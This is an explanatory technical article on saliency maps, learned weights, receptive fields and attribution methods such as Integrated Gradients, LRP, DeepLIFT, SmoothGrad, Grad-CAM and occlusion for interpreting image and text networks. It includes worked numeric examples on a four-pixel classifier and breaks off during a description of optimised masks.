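# Explaining image and text models by saliency maps, learned weights and receptive fields

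## What do saliency maps, learned weights and receptive fields each explain?

Saliency maps, weight visualisation and receptive-field analysis are three families of methods for explaining how a trained neural network turns an image or text into an output. A saliency map scores each part of one input by how much it mattered to one output, such as how much each pixel of a photograph mattered to the network's score for "dog". Weight visualisation displays the numbers that the network learned in training and applies to every input. Receptive-field analysis finds the region of the input that a single unit inside the network depends on, and the patterns in that region that activate the unit.

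Saliency maps, learned weights and receptive fields can look alike, because all three are often shown as small pictures with bright and dark patches. For a simple enough model, they are the same numbers. In a deep network they differ, and anyone who mistakes one for another will draw wrong conclusions about what the network does.

### Networks, scores and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are on examples with known answers. After training, the weights stay fixed. The model in Stanford CS231n's lecture slides *Image Classification* (2025) takes in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and outputs ten numbers, one per class. These outputs are called class scores, or logits.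 The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For example, scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 for three classes become 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

Explanations usually target a class's score rather than its probability. One reason is that the probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason for using the score when they generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, one of the first papers on saliency maps for deep networks.

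A model has layers of units between its input and output. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The function's output is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when each input value changes slightly. If a tiny increase in a pixel raises the dog score by twice that amount, the gradient at that pixel is 2. A saliency map uses gradients to describe how the output changes with the pixels while the weights are held fixed, whereas training uses them to describe how the loss changes with the weights.

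Many image networks contain convolutional layers, in which each unit takes its inputs from a small patch, say three by three pixels, through a grid of weights called the kernel. The layer applies the same kernel at every position, and the resulting grid of activations forms one channel. A second convolutional layer takes its patches from the first layer's grid, so each of its units depends on five by five pixels of the image. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, some researchers use "neuron" to mean the whole channel and others use it to mean a single position in the channel. A receptive field belongs to a single position, since a channel covers the entire image.

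A language model starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers from a learned table. All later arithmetic runs on these lists, so the gradient for one token is also a list, and a saliency method has to reduce it to a single score. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes one way to do this: multiply the gradient entry by entry with the embedding and add up the products.

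Tokens affect one another through attention. At each position, the model mixes the vectors of the tokens it may draw on, in proportions it computes anew for each text. People call these proportions attention weights, but they are not learned weights. They look like ready-made importance scores, and many researchers have presented them as explanations. *The elephant in the interpretability room* questions this practice because saliency methods already exist for that purpose.

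### A classifier with four pixels

Stanford CS231n has an example small enough to work by hand. The image has four pixels, with values 56 and 231 in the top row and 24 and 2 in the bottom row. The model is a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers and no ReLU. Its weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0, and its bias is 3.2, so the dog score is

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0.0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9

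Raising the third pixel from 24 to 25 increases the score by 2.1, to 440.0. The same one-step increase adds 1.5 to the score for the first pixel and 1.3 for the second, while changing the fourth has no effect. The gradient is therefore (1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0), which is the model's list of weights. Any other image would give the same gradient, because a linear model's saliency map does not depend on the input, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) observe in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*.

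The same four numbers serve as the saliency map and the picture of the weights, and they also show which part of the receptive field the classifier uses. The classifier's design connects the dog score to all four pixels, so together they form its theoretical receptive field. But the learned weight for the fourth pixel is zero, so changing that pixel never changes the score. In practice, the score depends only on the three pixels with non-zero weights.

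Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from this linear case. A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, so they approximated it near a given image with the best-fitting linear function. That function's weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and their sizes form the saliency map.

Even for a linear classifier, the saliency map leaves out the bias. The classifier has five parameters for "dog", but the map has only four numbers. Adding 100 to the bias raises the score to 537.9 but doesn't change the map. Srinivas and Fleuret consider this harmless for a linear model but not for a deep network, where every unit has its own bias.

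### The same classifier with one ReLU

The slides also give weights for "cat": 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a bias of 1.1. On the example image the cat sum is −96.8. Suppose a slightly larger model passes this sum through a ReLU and subtracts the result from the dog sum, so that evidence for a cat counts against a dog:

new dog score = dog sum − max(0, cat sum)

On the original image the ReLU outputs zero, so the new score is 437.9, as before. Darkening the second pixel from 231 to 20 raises the cat sum to 8.7, which the ReLU passes on unchanged, and the new score becomes 163.6 − 8.7 = 154.9. In the darkened image every pixel affects the score through both the dog sum and the cat sum, so the gradient for each pixel is its dog weight minus its cat weight.

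| | Original image (56, 231, 24, 2) | Darkened image (56, 20, 24, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat sum before the ReLU | −96.8 | 8.7 |
| New dog score | 437.9 | 154.9 |
| Saliency map (gradient) | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0 |
| Learned weights, dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 |
| Learned weights, cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 |
| Pixels that can affect the score | all four | all four |

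The fourth pixel has zero saliency on the original image, but on the darkened image it ties with the third pixel for the largest effect, even though the weights are the same. Neither row of weights alone matches the saliency map of the darkened image. The receptive field now includes the fourth pixel on both images, although its saliency is zero on the original.

That blank in the saliency map is correct only for small changes. If the fourth pixel of the original image rises from 2 to 52, the cat sum reaches 3.2, the ReLU becomes active and the dog score falls to 434.7. The saliency map alone doesn't show this. The cat weights and the receptive field both show that the fourth pixel can matter, but not whether it mattered for this image.

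Larger ReLU networks work in the same way. They are piecewise-linear models, which Srinivas and Fleuret describe as collections of linear models, each applying to its own region of possible inputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the weights produce the gradient. Each path from an input value to the output contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear function at its units, and the gradient is the sum of these contributions. A ReLU's slope is 1 when the sum it receives is positive and 0 when that sum is negative. A gradient saliency map therefore combines the network's weights along only the paths that the current input has not switched off.

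Here the gradient loses information because it leaves out the biases. In the small model, the constant term is 3.2 on the original image and 2.1 on the darkened one, and neither gradient contains it. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, for piecewise-linear models, no single saliency map can in general both depend only on which linear piece applies and contain enough information, together with the input, to recover the output.

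Weights are the most complete of the three and the hardest to interpret. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares them to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, which determine everything the program does but mean little until someone works out what the variables represent. In this analogy, a saliency map is like a record of a single run, and a receptive field is like a list of the input values that can affect one variable.

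### Local and global explanation

A local explanation concerns one prediction, as a saliency map does, while a global explanation concerns the model across all its inputs. Learned weights are global because the network applies the same weights to every input. A convolutional unit's receptive field, the region of the image that its connections let it draw on, is also the same for every image, but it describes only that unit, and a network may have millions of units.

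Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman produced both local and global explanations. For a local explanation, they computed the saliency map of a given photograph. For a global one, they generated an image that scores highly for a class, which shows how the network represents that class independently of any particular photograph. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe another global method, SAGE, which assigns each feature a share of the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset.

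The literature also uses "local" and "global" in another sense, and papers can apply the labels in opposite ways. In the linear example, we can explain the dog score with either the weights (1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0) or each weight times its pixel (84, 300.3, 50.4 and 0). *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the weights global and the products local, since the products change from image to image. Ancona and colleagues do the opposite. They call an attribution local if it describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, as the weight does, and global if it describes the feature's whole effect compared with a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image.

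Which list we use matters more than what we call it. The third pixel ranks first by weight, but the second ranks first by product because it is almost ten times as bright as the third. *The elephant in the interpretability room* calls the weight sensitivity and reserves the word saliency for the product, because a model can be sensitive to a word that contributed little to a particular prediction. The products add up to 434.7, which is the difference between this image's score and the 3.2 that a black image would get. This property is called completeness, and the plain gradient lacks it.

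### Two meanings of "saliency map"

The term "saliency map" was used in vision science before it was used to explain networks. There it means a model of what catches the eye. Niebur and Koch, in *Control of Selective Visual Attention*, defined it as encoding how conspicuous each part of the visual field is at a given instant, and built theirs from differences in colour, brightness, orientation and change over time. Such maps predict eye movements well, according to Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017).

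Neural networks now produce saliency maps of this older type too, so the two types are easy to confuse. *DeepFix* (2015) presents a convolutional network that takes in an image and outputs a saliency map predicting where people will fix their gaze. An explanatory saliency map would instead show which pixels led the network to predict a fixation at a certain spot.

The two kinds of map also need different evidence. Researchers can compare a predicted gaze map with eye-tracker recordings, but they can't use human gaze to check an explanatory map, because it describes the model. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanatory map will highlight the water, even if people look at the boat. The map also doesn't establish anything about boats themselves. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading such scores as causes in the world. That reading is valid only under assumptions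 about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A saliency map can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the dog's nose falls on the fourth pixel of the four-pixel image. A map that highlighted that pixel would satisfy most viewers, but it would be wrong for the linear classifier, because the dog score does not depend on that pixel.

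In their example of the danger, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing about it gives the judge a reason to doubt it.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights would reflect what the model relied on. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model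 and not need the explanation.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reports that researchers either ask people directly or compare the highlighted words with words that human annotators marked. Faithfulness has no known correct answers to compare against. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of ramen that a network correctly labelled "soup bowl". One saliency method highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of regions, and readers cannot tell which from the maps alone.

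Language models add another difficulty because they can write explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that these explanations are plausible by default because of how developers train the models, and that their plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. Each test relies on its own assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts faithfulness as an open validation problem.

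Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation approximates the model and therefore loses information, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a critic who searches will find such an input. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. By that standard, the gradient map of the ReLU model would be faithful enough for small changes to the original image, but not for a rise of 50 in the fourth pixel.

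## How is a saliency map computed from gradients?

The basic gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through a trained network. The linear approximation that Simonyan and colleagues use near a photograph I₀ is the first-order Taylor expansion of the class score S:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w has one entry for each input value, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528 entries. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the gradients for training, finds all of them at once. The forward pass computes the score and records which ReLUs are on. The backward pass starts with the number 1 at the score and works back to the pixels. It multiplies this value by each weight on the way, sets it to zero at each ReLU that is off, and adds the results wherever paths meet.

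For the darkened four-pixel image, the 1 reaches the dog sum unchanged but reaches the cat ReLU as −1, because the model subtracts the cat output. That ReLU is on, so the −1 passes through and multiplies the cat weights. The fourth pixel's gradient is therefore 0.0 − 2.0 = −2.0.

To turn w into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of every entry and then keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.5 for red, green and blue gets a saliency of 0.9. They reason that a small change to a pixel with high saliency has a large effect on the score, and that such pixels probably lie on the object.

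Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. On the darkened image, the third and fourth pixels, with gradients of 2.0 and −2.0, look equally bright, although brightening the third raises the dog score and brightening the fourth lowers it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, say that whether to keep the sign depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the standard dataset are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. For ordinary photographs, they got clearer maps from absolute values, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

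The gradient is computed for the class's raw score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. When Simonyan and colleagues generated class images from the probability, the images were less distinct. A saliency map of the probability would also be faintest for the most confident predictions. In the earlier softmax example, the second class has a probability of 0.87, and the gradient of that probability is about 0.11 times the difference between the second score's gradient and the first's. This factor shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

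### Saturation

A gradient can be zero at an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 it is flat, so the gradient is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives 2 × 0 = 0. Yet changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

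This is saturation, and it can occur even where the function isn't completely flat. Sarpong and Commey use the example 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. In an image classifier, a unit that responds to ears may already contribute all it can to the dog score. Small changes to the ears then leave the score unchanged, so the ears look unimportant on the map.

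### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

To get around flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance each input value has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the saturated function at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With a baseline of 1, the whole line lies in the flat region and the attribution is 0. Both attributions are correct because each equals the change in output as x rises from the baseline to 2.

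Integrated Gradients has the completeness property, which means that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Over each short step along the line from x′ to x, the change in F is the sum of the gradient entries multiplied by the changes in the inputs. Adding up the steps gives the total change in F, split among the inputs.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. For the saturated function, 20 points give 0.9 and 200 points give 0.99, if the slope at the corner counts as zero. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if the two differ.

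In the four-pixel classifier with one ReLU, the attributions depend on the baseline. The original image scores 437.9 and a black image scores 2.1, a difference of 435.8. Gradient times input adds up to only 434.7, the same total as for the linear classifier. The missing 1.1 comes from the cat ReLU, which is on for a black image and switches off about 1% of the way to the original. With the black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients includes that part of the path, and its attributions of about 83.9, 301.6, 50.4 and −0.04 add up to the full difference. If the darkened image is the baseline instead, only the second pixel differs from the original, so it receives the whole difference of 283.0 and the other three receive exactly zero.

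An attribution from Integrated Gradients therefore explains a comparison between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues say the baseline should have a score near zero and no signal of its own. A low score alone is not enough, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can also have an elephant score of zero, and traces of the microscope would then appear in the attribution. For object recognition, they recommend a black image.

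A black baseline also has a drawback, because any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a map made by multiplying gradients by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises the ball correctly. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same limitation.

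Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives, including the average training image, a heavily blurred copy of the input, and an average of the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. The choice of baseline can change the map drastically. They cite work in which a black baseline and an average-image baseline gave most attributions opposite signs for the same model and input. They do not consider this a failure of the method, as long as researchers state which baseline they used.

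The method also assumes a straight path from the baseline to the input. The path from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Other paths also satisfy completeness but divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two input features that play interchangeable roles in the model and equal each other in both the image and the baseline.

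### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score itself, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. In the most common version, the ε-rule, a unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum. Ancona and colleagues write the rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ

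where zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j, and bⱼ is the bias of unit j. The small number ε takes the sign of the sum it joins and prevents division by zero. It also absorbs some relevance when the contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory, as *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains.

The darkened image scores 154.9. With a negligible ε, the third pixel receives 50.4 as its share of the dog sum and −2.4 from the cat side, for a total of 48.0. The four pixels receive 72.8, 36.0, 48.0 and −4.0. These add up to 152.8, and the remaining 2.1 goes to the biases. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer only if it includes the biases' share. Other LRP rules divide relevance differently, such as the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers.

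DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the score's difference from a baseline score rather than the score itself. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, first run a reference input, which serves as the baseline, through the network and record every activation. Where backpropagation would multiply by the slope of a nonlinear function, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies by the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference.

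In the saturated function, as x goes from its reference value of 0 to 2, the sum 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the ReLU's output change to its input change is 0.5, so x receives an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT computes this in one backward pass.

Using differences from a reference also avoids sudden jumps in the attribution scores. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with a bias of −10. As x passes 10, the output starts to rise gradually from zero, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives x a score equal to the output, which is still close to zero.

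The Rescale rule can still mislead when a network computes the smaller of two inputs, because it assigns all the credit to one of them although the output depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule for such cases, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network multiplies activations together, as the gates in some recurrent networks do.

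### Where the methods coincide

LRP gave the darkened image the same pixel scores as gradient times input, such as 56 × 1.3 = 72.8 and 20 × 1.8 = 36.0. Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule, with a negligible ε, always matches gradient times input when every nonlinearity in the network is a ReLU. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states the same theorem. Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network must have no biases, but the proof doesn't need it, and the scores here match even though the four-pixel model has biases.

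The ε-rule therefore also suffers from saturation in ReLU networks. At x = 2, the saturated function's ReLU outputs zero, so it passes back no relevance and x receives 0. Smilkov and colleagues list LRP among the methods that address saturation, but the ε-rule does not address it in ReLU networks.

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input, the ε-rule, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all agree if the baseline is black, and all are complete. Dimming an image by half halves every sum in such a network, so no ReLU switches on or off between a black image and the input, and the gradient stays constant along the whole line between them. Sarpong and Commey's table lists gradient times input as complete only for linear models, which leaves out this case. *Robust Explainability* wrongly equates DeepLIFT with gradient times input without conditions. For the saturated function, which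 has biases, DeepLIFT gives 1 and gradient times input gives 0.

In networks with biases, DeepLIFT usually gives results close to those of Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues found very high correlations between the two methods on several image classifiers, and they recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation, except in networks that multiply activations.

DeepLIFT can, however, give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair:

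ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give equal outputs for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad depend only on the function, a property that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey credit the Rescale rule with this property in one table and mark it as conditional in another, but the two networks show that the rule does not have it in general. Whether this counts against DeepLIFT depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output may want attributions that depend on its internal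 computation.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like static, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of this comes from gradients that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved from one photograph to a second that looked identical to a person and that the network classified correctly all the way, and the gradient at a single pixel swung widely. SmoothGrad averages out such swings. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

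SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

M is the gradient map, and the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On a large classifier of photographs, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is visual inspection of 200 images, in which Smilkov and colleagues judged its maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels could accurately show what the network relies on, in which case smoothing would hide that information.

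Smoothing also changes the function being explained. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at each image is the average output over noisy copies. Averaging absolute values instead does not give the gradient of that blurred model. The usual amount of noise also doesn't solve saturation. For the saturated function at x = 2, with inputs ranging from 0 to 2 and 20% noise, SmoothGrad gives an average gradient of about 0.006, because fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred falls below 1, where the slope is not zero.

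### DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation get sharper pictures by changing what happens at each ReLU in the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation deep inside the network. Their DeconvNet keeps that activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse:

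1. Undo the pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the forward pass records where that value was, and the DeconvNet puts the signal back there.
2. Set negative values to zero.
3. Apply the layer's own kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally.

DeconvNet repeats these steps for each layer down to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs. There, ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU was off in the forward pass, while DeconvNet ignores the forward pass and blocks any negative signal.

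Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without max-pooling, so there were no recorded positions to guide the reversal, and DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable images from its higher layers. Their Guided Backpropagation applies both blocks together. If a signal of 5 or −5 arrives at a ReLU that received a sum of 3 or −3, the rules pass on the following:

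| Sum in the forward pass | Signal in the backward pass | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −3 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding negative signals removes evidence against the class. On the darkened four-pixel image, the signal at the cat ReLU is −1, so both DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation drop it. The map becomes 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0, which are just the dog weights, and the fourth pixel gets zero even though its gradient ties for the largest. Guided Backpropagation also produces much the same pictures whether the network's weights are trained or random, which is a serious failure for an explanation of a trained model.

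### Grad-CAM

A sharp map may still fail to separate one class from another. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a dog and a cat for which Guided Backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for the two classes. The paper's method, also called Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Units there respond to larger and more meaningful parts of an image than units in earlier layers do, such as parts of an object. They are also still arranged in a spatial grid, which is lost in the fully connected layers that follow.

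Grad-CAM first gives each channel k of the layer a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the Z positions in that channel. It then adds up the channels' activations A with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ,ᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose a layer has two channels on a two-by-two grid. The first has an activation of 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5, and the second has an activation of 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −1. All other activations are zero. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right, and the final ReLU leaves only the 2. Selvaraju and colleagues include this ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the intended object.

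A Grad-CAM map is coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Smoothly enlarging the grid to fit the image makes the map look more precise than it is. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps separate classes less well. To add fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by the Guided Backpropagation map. The resulting method, Guided Grad-CAM, also has the faults of Guided Backpropagation.

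One test of how well the maps locate objects compares a box around the largest bright region with boxes drawn by people. On VGG-16, the localization error for the network's top prediction was 56.5% for these maps, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps. This test does not measure how faithfully the maps explain the network's prediction.

Averaging the gradients over a channel can also misrepresent the model. If the gradient is +1 on the left half of a channel and −1 on the right half, the average is zero and the channel disappears from the map, even though every position in it affects the score. HiResCAM, a later variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

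### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention, as a language model processes tokens. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad work on it unchanged because they need only derivatives. DeepLIFT is harder to apply because attention multiplies activations together.

Based on a literature search that ran to the end of 2024, Sarpong and Commey describe two methods as standard for transformers. One is attention rollout, which follows attention through the layers. It averages each layer's table of attention weights with the identity matrix, then multiplies the results. The averaging accounts for the connections that carry each patch's vector past the attention step. For example, in an image with two patches, the first might place 0.8 of its attention on itself and 0.2 on the second, and the second might place 0.4 on the first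 and 0.6 on itself. The averaged rows are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). After two layers with these weights, the first patch draws 0.83 from itself and 0.17 from the second.

Rollout doesn't use the class score, so it gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat". It also leaves out the layers between the attention layers. Transformer relevance propagation extends LRP to address both limitations. It starts from a class score and passes relevance back through all of these layers.

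### What each method needs, costs and assumes

The table's compute and completeness entries are based on Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, with the corrections given above for gradient times input, DeepLIFT and biases. One pass means one forward and one backward run through the network.

| Method | Needs | Cost in passes | Complete? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives | 1 | No | The slope at the input reflects importance |
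| Gradient times input | Derivatives | 1 | Only in special cases, such as linear models and ReLU networks without biases | Zero stands for absence |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives and a baseline | 20 to 300 | Yes | The baseline stands for absence, and the model behaves sensibly along the line |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives and a noise level | About 50 | No | Fluctuations over tiny distances carry no information |
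| DeconvNet | A modified backward pass and recorded pooling positions | 1 | No | Negative signals are dispensable |
| Guided Backpropagation | A modified backward pass | 1 | No | Negative signals are dispensable |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer | 1 | No | An average gradient sums up a whole channel |
| LRP | Access to every layer and a rule for each | 1 | Yes, counting what the biases absorb | The rules divide relevance sensibly |
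| DeepLIFT | Access to every layer and a baseline | 1, plus a forward run on the baseline | Yes, unless the network multiplies activations | Ratios of differences can replace slopes |

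## How is importance measured by removing parts of the input?

A removal method deletes part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. This is a larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes. Most removal methods only need to run the model, so they also work when its weights and gradients are unavailable. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods differ in just three choices: how they remove a part, which output they track, and how they turn the results into an explanation.

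That last choice can change the answer completely, even for a model with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

When the inputs are 0 or 1, this function is a logical OR. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and x₁ and x₂ are each 1 when the corresponding dog is visible. The dog score f is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At this input, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 0, and the gradient for x₂ is likewise 0, so a gradient map would be blank.

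### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability a network gave the correct class at each position, a method now called occlusion. In a picture of a pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". With the face covered and the ball in view, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

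Occlusion gives each dog in the OR example an importance of 0, because when one dog is covered, the other keeps the score at 1. A square large enough to cover both would lower the score to 0. An occlusion map therefore depends on the size of the square, and a small square misses evidence that appears twice.

### Random masks

Finding duplicated evidence requires removing several parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image I by N random masks M, whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (unchanged). The importance of pixel u is

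importance(u) = 1 / (E[M] × N) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(u)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and E[M] is the average mask value. For masks of only zeros and ones, this estimates the average score over the masks that leave pixel u visible. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones, which RISE enlarges smoothly to the size of the image and shifts by a random amount. Switching single pixels on and off would need far more masks, and slight changes in pixel values can make a network's scores swing.

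In one test, the image network ResNet50 predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

In the OR example, the score is 1 whenever either dog is visible, so RISE gives each dog a value of 1. A tree in the background would get 0.75, because three quarters of the masks leave at least one dog visible. RISE values have no natural zero, so only comparisons within a map are informative.

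### Optimised masks

Instead of sampling masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single good one. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, by minimising

λ × Σ(1 − m) + f(masked image)

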